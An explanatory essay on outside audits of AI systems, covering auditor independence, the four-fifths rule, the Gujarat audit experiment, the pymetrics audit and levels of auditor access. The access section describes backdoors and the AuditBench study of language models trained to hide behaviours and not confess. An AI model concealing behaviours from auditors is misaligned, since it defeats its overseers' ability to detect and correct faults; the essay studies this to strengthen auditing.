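# Third-party audits of AI systems and how audited firms respond

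## What an outside audit of an AI system is

A third-party audit of an AI system is a systematic check of the system, or of the company responsible for it, by someone who does not build, sell or use the system. The auditor compares what they find with stated criteria, such as a law, a technical standard or the company's own claims, and reports a conclusion. Auditors have examined hiring software, face recognition, criminal risk scores and social media feeds, and more recently the general-purpose models of the leading AI developers.

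The usual reason for an outside audit is a conflict of interest. A firm that sells an AI system gains from a good result and also holds most of the information needed to judge the system. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) liken self-assessment to companies checking their own homework, and argue that company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains all face more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI does.

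AI auditing is a young practice. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) quotes Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, as saying that it "isn't really a thing at this point". Many more people do it now, but they still disagree about what to call it. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the US advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), found that people use "audit", "impact assessment", "red teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably.

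### The parts of an audit

An audit has an object, criteria, evidence, an opinion and a reader who can act on the opinion. The most explicit version of this scheme is in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) by Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, most of whom work for BABL AI, a company that sells audits. They model their "criterion audit" on financial auditing. In a criterion audit, an independent auditor determines whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a law or other standard.

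The object of an audit is what the auditor examines, and the auditor has to specify its version and the period covered. AI companies change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

The criteria are conditions that an auditor can check, all of which the system must meet. "The hiring tool is fair" is too vague, because two competent auditors could look at the same data and disagree. A criterion that they could check is "The tool advanced women at no less than 80% of the rate for men last year." Lam and colleagues want the criteria to be public, so that readers can see what a pass means. Bogen adds that evaluators should fix the acceptable range before they run the test. Criteria can also be too easy to meet. If the only criterion is the firm's own claim that it thought about safety before release, an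 auditor can confirm it, but people will learn little from the result.

In a direct assessment, the auditor runs the tests, while in an indirect verification, the firm runs them and the auditor reviews its records to judge whether the work was sound. Lam and colleagues prefer verification, partly because it is cheaper for firms with their own audit teams, and partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may not be detached enough to judge them. They concede that direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping, which seems the larger concern when the firm has a reason to make its results look good. Both methods depend on what the firm lets the auditor see, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) argues that sending inputs to a system and reading its outputs is not enough.

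The opinion is the auditor's formal conclusion, for example positive, positive with comments, or negative. This distinguishes an audit from an impact assessment, which typically ends in an open-ended list of risks. An opinion covers only the criteria used to reach it, though readers often take it to cover more. Brundage and colleagues call this the "expectations gap", a term from accounting. For example, people believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud when the auditor's job was much narrower.

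After an audit, someone has to read the report and be able to act on it, whether that is a regulator, a customer, an investor, a court, or the people the system evaluates. Lam and colleagues therefore require firms to publish at least part of the result. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information, which leads to accountability only if others understand and use it.

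### Evaluation, red teaming, certification and inspection

In an internal evaluation, a developer measures its own system, for example by scoring a new model on a set of medical questions before release. Auditors use evaluations too, but a score alone is not an audit, because there is no independent examiner and often no standard that the score must meet.

Red teaming is adversarial testing in which people try to make a system misbehave, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon. Bogen separates two uses of it. A team looking for unforeseen harms needs many kinds of testers who are free to choose their own methods, while a team testing a particular safeguard needs specialists and a fixed protocol. Both mainly produce a collection of failures. If a team finds none, that shows only that these testers did not break the system in the time they had, not that the system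 meets a standard.

Certification is the grant of a label or certificate, often based on an audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes how this works under the EU's AI Act for certain high-risk systems, including biometric ones such as face recognition. Before such a system goes on the market with a CE label, a "notified body" (an independent organisation designated by a member state) examines its technical documentation and development process. Some current American proposals would have private "independent verification organisations" certify AI models, according to CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). An audit doesn't have to lead to a certificate, and an auditor can publish a negative opinion about a product that stays on sale.

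A government inspection is a check by a public agency under its legal powers, as when the US Food and Drug Administration inspects a food plant. Lam and colleagues count inspections as a kind of external audit, and the methods overlap. But an inspector's agency can usually punish a firm for what the inspection finds, while a private auditor has to hand the findings to someone else.

### Who starts the audit and what it covers

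In an internal audit, an organisation's own staff examine its systems, ideally from a unit separate from the product team. Lam and colleagues give the example of the model reviews that the US Federal Reserve required of banks in its supervisory letter SR 11-7. Internal auditors can see a great deal, but Verma and colleagues note that firms rarely share the results with outsiders.

A firm arranges a commissioned audit with an outside auditor, and usually pays for it, either by choice or because a law requires it. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, for example, requires an independent "bias audit" of automated tools used in hiring and promotion. How independent the auditor can be depends heavily on who chooses and pays them.

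An uninvited audit happens without the firm's consent. The best-known example in AI is the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a score that US courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants.

The uninvited audit is much older than AI. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* traces it to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, which in the 1970s studied how sellers and landlords treated minority home buyers and renters. In a later study, the economists Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers to about 150 car dealerships. Paired testers differed in race or gender but wore similar clothes, followed the same script and bargained for the same model of car. The dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men. Marianne Bertrand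 and Sendhil Mullainathan later answered job advertisements with pairs of invented résumés that were identical except for the name. White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. Researchers use the same design when they send matched inputs to an algorithm and compare the outputs.

People disagree about whether an uninvited examination of an AI system counts as an audit. Lam and colleagues say that conventionally it does not, because the examiner has no formal access to the system. The AI Now Institute, however, uses "third-party audit" for work by journalists, researchers and others with no contract with the target, such as *Gender Shades*, a study of commercial face analysis. The wider usage, which covers both commissioned and uninvited work, is more helpful here because the two have opposite weaknesses. A commissioned auditor may see inside the system but has a client who could narrow the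 questions or soften the findings, while an uninvited auditor has no client but often has to work from the outside.

Audits also differ in how much they take in:

- **A model.** An auditor might retrain a language model slightly on new examples, a process called fine-tuning, to see whether this strips out its trained refusals.
- **A product.** An auditor might collect the posts that a social media feed actually showed to volunteers. The result reflects the model together with the interface, the settings and the users.
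- **A whole company.** An auditor might read board minutes, interview staff and check computing records to learn how the company decides that a model is safe to release.

Brundage and colleagues argue that audits of the most capable AI should cover the whole company. A model can pass every test while the company guards it badly against theft, and a company can do harm with a model it uses internally and never releases. They call drawing a conclusion about the whole from one component an "abstraction error". The argument is sound, but company-wide audits cost more and rely more on judgement than narrow ones, such as an audit of a hiring tool, where outsiders can check the arithmetic.

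### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members whom a system selects or approves. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The *parity gap* is the difference between two groups' selection rates.

Suppose that a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women:

- selection rates: 50/100 = 0.50 for men and 40/100 = 0.40 for women
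- impact ratio for women: 0.40/0.50 = 0.8
- parity gap: 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points

The ratio and the gap can lead to different conclusions, so whoever picks the measure has some influence over the audit's result. If the tool selected 5 of 100 men and 4 of 100 women, the impact ratio would still be 0.8, but the gap would shrink to 1 percentage point. If it selected 90 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women, the gap would be 10 points again, but the ratio would rise to 0.89.

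In the United States, the usual threshold for the impact ratio is four-fifths, or 0.8. It comes from 1978 guidelines in the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination. Federal agencies will generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", and will generally not regard a rate above four-fifths as such evidence (EEOC, 2024). The ratio in the example above is exactly 0.8, which the rule does not cover. With one woman fewer, it would be 0.78, below the threshold.

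Raghavan and Kim (2026) observe in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that computer scientists often use the ratio of two groups' selection rates to measure whether a tool complies with discrimination law. In their example, 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants receive a benefit. The ratio is 74%, which is below the rule's 80% threshold, so the practice fails.

The guidelines themselves are more cautious than that use of them. Under them, a smaller difference may count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. With 100 men and 100 women, a tool that treated the sexes alike would still produce a gap of 10 points or more, in one direction or the other, about 16% of the time by chance, according to a standard statistical test. With 1,000 of each and the same selection rates, chance would almost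 never produce such a gap, yet the impact ratio would be 0.8 in both cases. An employer whose tool has a low ratio can still defend it by validating it, for instance with evidence that its scores predict job performance. Conversely, *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that passing a fairness test does not certify that a system is fair.

The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In May 2023, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* discussed how existing discrimination law might apply to AI hiring tools. The commission has since moved to rescind the 1978 guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and noted that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. No final rule seems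 to have appeared by early December 2026. Auditors can calculate an impact ratio whatever the commission decides.

### The argument for auditing

A correct ratio in a report does nothing for the next applicant. Bogen notes that nearly all the goals people set for AI assessment presume that it will somehow push institutions to reduce the risks it detects, and that they differ dramatically about how. Spelled out, the case for auditing rests on four premises:

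1. The auditor can find the fault.
2. The auditor will report it.
3. Someone with power over the firm will act on the report.
4. The firm will then fix the fault, and not merely the test result.

An outside audit needs access to the relevant data, an auditor willing to report what it finds, and readers who can act on the report. Any one of these can be missing while the others are present. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.7. The auditor may miss the disparity because the firm supplies data only for a job where the two rates happen to match. The auditor may also find it but leave it out of the report to keep the client. Or the report may be complete and public, but the regulator has no staff to read it and the rejected women don't know it exists.

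The last failure is the hardest to see from outside. The firm could let five more women through the screening stage, which would raise the ratio to 0.8, and then reject all five at interview. The next audit of the screening tool would show a better result, but the firm would hire the same people. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to work towards a measure once it becomes a target, at the expense of what it was meant to measure.

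The argument needs all four premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each premise had an 80% chance (an invented figure) of being true given the ones before it, there would be about a 41% chance that all four were true.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a firm expecting independent review may also invest in better safeguards earlier in development. But a firm has little reason to prepare if it expects the auditor to miss faults or keep quiet about them, or expects everyone to ignore the report.

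## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most commissioned audits, the audited firm picks the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next time. This can discourage auditors from reporting the faults they find, because those known to be strict may lose business to lenient ones, even if nobody offers a bribe or asks for a particular result.

Making the fee independent of the result solves only part of the problem, because the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Firms do change auditors, as X did under the EU's platform rules, but a change alone doesn't show why. Brundage and colleagues point out that even unpaid evaluators may hesitate to embarrass an AI developer because they want access to its next model.

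They also describe conflicts of interest in other industries. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and about $27 million for consulting, so it was checking work it had helped to design. In aviation, the US regulator delegated so much authority to Boeing that Boeing's own employees certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees said they felt "undue pressure" from management. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

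People remember these cases because something went badly wrong, so we can't learn from them how often auditors slant their reports or whether different rules would prevent it. The best evidence on both questions comes from an experiment with factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

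On paper, the rules were strict. Audit team members needed relevant degrees, and the team had to renew its certification every two years. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant (the most common kind) cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

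Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, they put a random half of the plants under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

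1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

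Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old rules, where the auditors had no reason to expect them. Auditors had reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, and that 73% of the plants were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. The auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

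At plants under the old rules, auditors reported about 84% of readings across all pollutants as within the limits, while the engineers found about 56%. The new rules shrank this gap by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Some false reporting continued, and auditors still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the engineers did.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

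Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

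The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants. The new rules did not get more plants to file audit reports. In both groups, roughly three in ten filed none in a given year, usually saying that the rules did not apply to them.

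Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them produced the results. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they thought that some would fail alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could still look for a lenient one. If auditors were assigned but nobody checked them, plants could bribe them.

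Two findings give some indication of the separate effects. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to reports under the old rules. This suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed at the start of the year could explain the rise. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after engineers had re-checked one of their clients in that group.

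### From factories to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Their finding about auditors is the most likely to carry over to AI, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to factories. Qualified, certified auditors who risked losing their licences still filed false reports when their clients chose and paid them, and the same audit firms reported more truthfully when the incentives changed.

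The remedy is harder to transfer, because re-checking requires a measurement that a second person can repeat. An engineer can take another sample from the same chimney, and a second auditor can recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from the same records. But if two auditors disagree about whether an AI developer has adequate safeguards against misuse, there is no agreed way to tell which of them is right, let alone whether one was trying to please the client. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. That would expose some careless or biased work, although auditors can agree because they make the same mistake.

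Better reports also helped in Gujarat because the regulator could act on them. If no agency can penalise an AI company for bad audit results, more truthful audits will probably have less effect on what the company does.

The biggest difference between AI audits and the Gujarat audits may be who decides what to measure. In Gujarat, regulations fixed the list of pollutants and the format of the report, so a plant that wanted a good result needed a false reading. An AI firm can often get a good result without falsifying anything, by agreeing with the auditor to run only tests that the firm expects to pass.

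### The pymetrics audit

The audit of pymetrics, an American hiring company, is a hard case because the auditors took unusual care over their independence but still worked within a narrow scope they had agreed with the client. Applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to pick out applicants who play like the employer's successful staff. The company said it tested every model against the four-fifths rule before release, and in 2020 it paid a team from Northeastern University to check this.

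Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, published the results in 2021. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper says that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors asked five questions:

1. Does the code calculate impact ratios correctly, in the way that the company's documents describe?
2. Do the models use race or gender as an input?
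3. Could someone get a biased model past the tests by supplying corrupted or rigged training data?
4. Are there safeguards against mistakes or misconduct by the company's own staff?
5. Does the way the company prepares its data, for example by filling in missing values, undermine the tests?

The Northeastern University team that audited pymetrics considered working for free, but worried that this would set a precedent few other auditors could afford to follow. Instead, pymetrics paid the university a grant. The auditors kept the right to publish unfavourable results and did not tell the company which tests they would run. Unusually, the university has published the contract, budget and work plan on its *Algorithm Audits* page.

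The contract between Northeastern University and pymetrics set the price at $104,465 and barred the company from editing the findings. The company had 30 days to review a draft before publication, and if the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problems and have the report describe the fixes. Either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. In principle, pymetrics could have used this to leave an audit that was going badly, but the project was due to last only about four months.

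Because the contract is public, outsiders can also check what the auditors said about it. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, described all the payments as "up-front", but the contract split the fee into three instalments, with the last due within 30 days of the project's completion date. The 2021 paper says the auditors received all the money before they delivered their findings, which is consistent with the contract and is a more important safeguard than being paid up front.

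The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed. The code calculated the ratios correctly and did not use race or gender as inputs, and the auditors failed in their attempts to get a biased model past the tests. Nothing in the software stopped an employee from releasing an untested model, but staff had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a second data scientist reviewed. Some groups had more missing data than others, but filling the gaps in other ways made little difference to the ratios.

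The audit's omissions matter as much as its findings. Wilson and colleagues had agreed beforehand not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of groups, such as Black women. They did not look at whether the games predict job performance. They also did not audit the company's yearly checks on models already in use, so their verdict covered tests on a reference sample of past players, not the results for people who later applied. They assumed that the code and data they received were representative, although they watched an employee build and release a model.

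Critics of this kind of audit object that the developer decides in advance which concerns the audit will cover, usually bias between legally protected groups. The objection is reasonable here because, with enough applicants, choosing by coin toss would also pass the four-fifths rule, even though it is a poor way to hire. In the auditors' defence, they openly listed what they excluded, the rule came from federal regulators, and computer scientists were not the right people to judge psychological tests.

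But people can easily mistake a narrow finding for a broad one. Frida Polli of pymetrics, who co-wrote the paper, later said that the company had hired the team to ensure its tests "didn't produce a disparate impact on race or gender", according to Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*. The auditors had confirmed only that the company's procedure for testing its standard models before release worked as described.

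*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4 million real applications that pymetrics had scored between December 2018 and December 2022. With all jobs pooled, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the 0.8 threshold. But in about 11% of the individual positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

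The later data shows that applicants could infer little from the "passed" result about how the tool would treat them. The Northeastern team did not necessarily make a mistake. A model can pass on a reference sample and fail on real applicants if the people who apply for a particular job differ from the sample, and the later data also covers models from before and after the audit.

pymetrics deserves some credit for the discovery, because it gave Bommasani and colleagues the data under an agreement that it could not edit, restrict or veto their research. Its current owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment from Fortune, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. He also reports the researchers' worry that their findings could discourage other vendors from sharing data. If so, firms may learn from this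 case to agree only to narrow audits.

### Remedies and their limits

The obvious remedy is for someone other than the audited firm to pay. Brundage and colleagues list candidates including insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the whole industry. They find insurers promising because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But an insurer has little reason to investigate harms that its policies don't cover, such as when applicants are rejected, never find out why and never sue. If an industry body ran the levy, the audited firms could still collectively influence the auditors. Brundage and colleagues find too little evidence to recommend any one funding model, but they call for progress by the end of 2026.

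Random assignment removes the firm's power to choose its auditor, and the Gujarat experiment supports it, at least in combination with other measures. It needs legal force, because a company that volunteers for an audit can withdraw if it dislikes the auditor it draws. It also needs enough auditors who can do the same work. That seems feasible for hiring tools, where much of the work is arithmetic on selection rates, but it would be much harder for the most advanced AI models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing the safety of these models, many of them in specialised organisations. Apollo Research, for example, concentrates on deception by AI models and SecureBio on biological risks, so a random draw between them could easily produce the wrong expert.

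Cooling-off periods, which stop people from moving straight from an audited firm to its auditor or the other way, can worsen the same shortage of experts. Without them, an auditor might go easy on a former colleague or a future employer. But recent employees often understand a company's systems best, and many own shares in it that they can't sell quickly because the company is private. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting such people do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it, and barring lead auditors from holding a direct stake in the company. In the pymetrics audit, the lead auditor promised not to work for the company's competitors. This protected the company's secrets, but it was not a cooling-off rule, which would have restricted work for pymetrics itself.

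Disclosing fees costs less and needs no new institution. Readers can judge a report better if they know how much the client paid the auditor and what share of the auditor's income that was. In some other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees counts as a threat to its independence. A specialised AI auditor could hardly stay below that level, because there are so few leading developers. Disclosure also leaves the auditor with an incentive to please the client. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), a later audit of the pymetrics tool, states that "the payment of fees is unrelated to the decision rendered". Even if that is true, a stricter auditor might not get the next contract. Publishing the whole contract, as Northeastern did, is more informative because it shows the agreed scope as well as the fee.

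Accreditation would require auditors to prove their competence. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity. This would help customers avoid unqualified auditors, and training academics could relieve the shortage of auditors. But auditors in Gujarat had to be certified, and many still filed false reports. Accreditation doesn't test whether competent auditors will do an audit properly when a client would prefer otherwise. Introducing it too early could also lock in immature methods and keep out newcomers with better ones.

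For these reasons, accreditation probably needs a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their credentials. Brundage and colleagues want an AI equivalent of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The AI body would set standards, inspect auditors' work and punish serious violations. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, the part of the proposal closest to the engineers' visits in Gujarat.

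Such a body could itself fall under the influence of AI companies, auditors or a government. To reduce that danger, the paper proposes drawing funding from several sources, filling much of the board from outside both industries and letting several governments appoint members. These safeguards would help, but they would make the body slower to set up, and it would still need people who understand the technology well enough to challenge the auditors' judgments. The accounting board's record is also mixed. Its inspections have exposed poor work but have not ended it, and inspectors have repeatedly found auditors ticking boxes and paying too little attention to detail. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI, which would gain business if audits became more common but would also be subject to the new body's oversight.

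I think the strongest case is for combining random assignment with re-checking, since each covers a weakness of the other. Someone other than the audited firm would still have to set the minimum questions an audit must ask. Otherwise, an auditor assigned at random and paid from a central fund could ask pymetrics the same five questions and pass it again.

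## What the auditor is allowed to see

Even an auditor with no reason to please the firm can find faults only in what it can examine. An auditor that can send applications to a hiring tool and read the scores can compare how the tool scores two groups, but can't learn whether the company knew about a disparity before it sold the tool.

Researchers usually distinguish *black-box* access, where the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, from *white-box* access, where it sees everything inside the model, and call anything in between *grey-box*. Papers use "grey-box" differently, so a reader can't tell from the label alone what the auditor saw. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses it for partial access to a model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to a system's logs and prompts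 without any of the internals.

### Outputs only

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Their main reason is that outputs are evidence about the particular system that people will use. Models with the same training data or design can still differ in accuracy and fairness because of their developers' other choices. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, which reading the plans can't replace.

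Black-box access also has practical advantages. Auditors can try cases that haven't come up yet and reuse a test after the developer rebuilds the model. The firm doesn't have to hand over its code or data. Software will also score thousands of applications on request, whereas a human hiring panel would need days and could behave better while an auditor watched. But a firm can alter its system's answers for an audit, so Cen and Alur go too far in saying that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. They leave the problem of altered answers to future work.

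Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testers can't try every input, so getting no harmful answers proves little. This matters most for rare failures, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Black-box testers also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, they may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer.

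The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because Cen and Alur call black-box access necessary but not always sufficient. An earlier version of their paper, *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, already lists blind spots, including what the developer intended and information that an injured person might need in court. How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. An auditor can check a hiring tool's selection rates using only its outputs for a realistic set of applicants. But outputs are not enough to show that a chatbot will never help anyone build a weapon, because that claim covers every possible input.

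### How many outputs are enough

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor first writes the requirement as a number that must be zero or less, such as the parity gap minus the largest gap allowed. The auditor then adopts a presumption, which statisticians call the null hypothesis, and drops it only when the evidence would be very unlikely if it were true. The auditor must also decide in advance how often they are willing to accuse a compliant system, conventionally 5% of the time, and what to assume about the data, for example that the records are a random sample of applicants.

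Whether the auditor presumes compliance or noncompliance determines who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, the firm gains by sharing little data, because limited evidence rarely overturns a presumption. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the firm has to supply enough data to clear itself. New York City's hiring law calls for enough data to reach statistical significance but doesn't specify the presumption. If the presumption is compliance, a fair tool can't meet that standard, because a significant result can only be evidence against the presumption.

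Suppose that a hiring tool selects about half of all applicants. The auditor presumes that there is no gap between two groups of equal size, tests at the 5% level, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (the test's *power*). The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / gap²

where 0.5 is the selection rate, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives:

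- for a 10-point gap, 3.92 / 0.10², or about 390 people per group
- for a 5-point gap, 3.92 / 0.05², or about 1,570 people per group

Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many people. With only 390 people per group, the auditor would detect a real 5-point gap about 29% of the time. The rest of the time, the auditor would report no significant difference, and many readers would take this to mean that there was no difference.

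If the presumption were reversed, a firm with too little data would fail the audit. Suppose the firm had to show at the 5% level that the gap was under 5 percentage points. With 390 people per group, it would fail even if the two observed selection rates were identical. With about 1,710 per group, a tool that treated the groups alike would pass 80% of the time.

Suppose the auditor has 1,570 people per group and finds selection rates of 50% and 45%. The difference is statistically significant, but the impact ratio is 0.9, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. The test can't determine whether the statistical significance or the impact ratio matters more. Nor can it identify the cause of the gap, which could be unrepresentative training data, a question that penalises career breaks, or a real difference in qualifications between the two groups of applicants.

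An audit result may also no longer hold after an update. A firm can keep the same model and still change its behaviour with a new filter or different instructions, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". The auditor then has to test again, and each repeat makes a false alarm more likely. In 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a tool with no gap has about a 64% chance of failing at least once.

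### Model internals

To find the cause of a fault, an auditor may need to look inside the model. White-box access lets the auditor see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the values it computes while processing an input), and fine-tune it (train it further). Casper and colleagues argue that this allows much stronger tests. Auditors can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. They can also use fine-tuning to look for dangerous knowledge that doesn't normally show up in the model's answers.

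White-box access may provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the chatbot would be unlikely to tailor its answers to that claim. A black-box tester could only collect conversations in which no pandering appeared.

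Auditors who can look inside a model also need to be able to interpret what they find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well current tools do this. They trained 56 versions of the open language model Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

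The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used only the model's outputs, raised this to 58.0%. A second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average with the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly reduced it with models that had stronger training against confessing. A tool meant to make the models more honest cut overall success to 22.3%. With this tool, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

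These results weaken the case for white-box access without refuting it. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge naturally, and their main results come from a single base model. They also didn't try fine-tuning, one of the main uses of white-box access. The best outputs-only tool needed to send text in a way that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow, so a firm that limits auditors to its public product may be withholding the most useful form of black-box access.

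Even an auditor who could interpret the weights perfectly couldn't tell from them what the developer knew or whether the firm had supplied the same model it sells.

### Training data and documents

Some faults are easier to find in a model's training data than in the model itself. By examining widely used training datasets, researchers have found hateful content and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Auditors can also check whether test questions were in the training data, which would inflate the model's score. But data alone is weak evidence of how a model behaves. If women make up 10% of a hiring tool's training examples, the auditor has a reason to test the tool's results for a disparity between men and women but hasn't yet found one.

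Details of the training procedure can also point to the source of a problem. Around 2017, Facebook's feed-ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. The public learned this from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure could have made Facebook justify the weighting or drop it. An outsider looking only at the feed would have struggled to identify the weighting as a cause.

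Reports of a firm's own tests are useful if they contain enough detail. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from yes-or-no statements about the tests to full reports with transcripts. For example, a developer might test a model only with its safeguards switched on, and so understate what the model could do if someone got around them. An auditor could notice this in a full report but not in a one-line statement that the results were satisfactory.

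Documents are better evidence of what a firm planned than of what it did. A completed release checklist may mean that staff did the checks or only that someone ticked the boxes.

### Records of decisions

Records of a system's past decisions give an auditor more direct evidence of what happened to real people. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm that the Dutch tax administration used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The institute had only group totals of past decisions and couldn't query the model, yet its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

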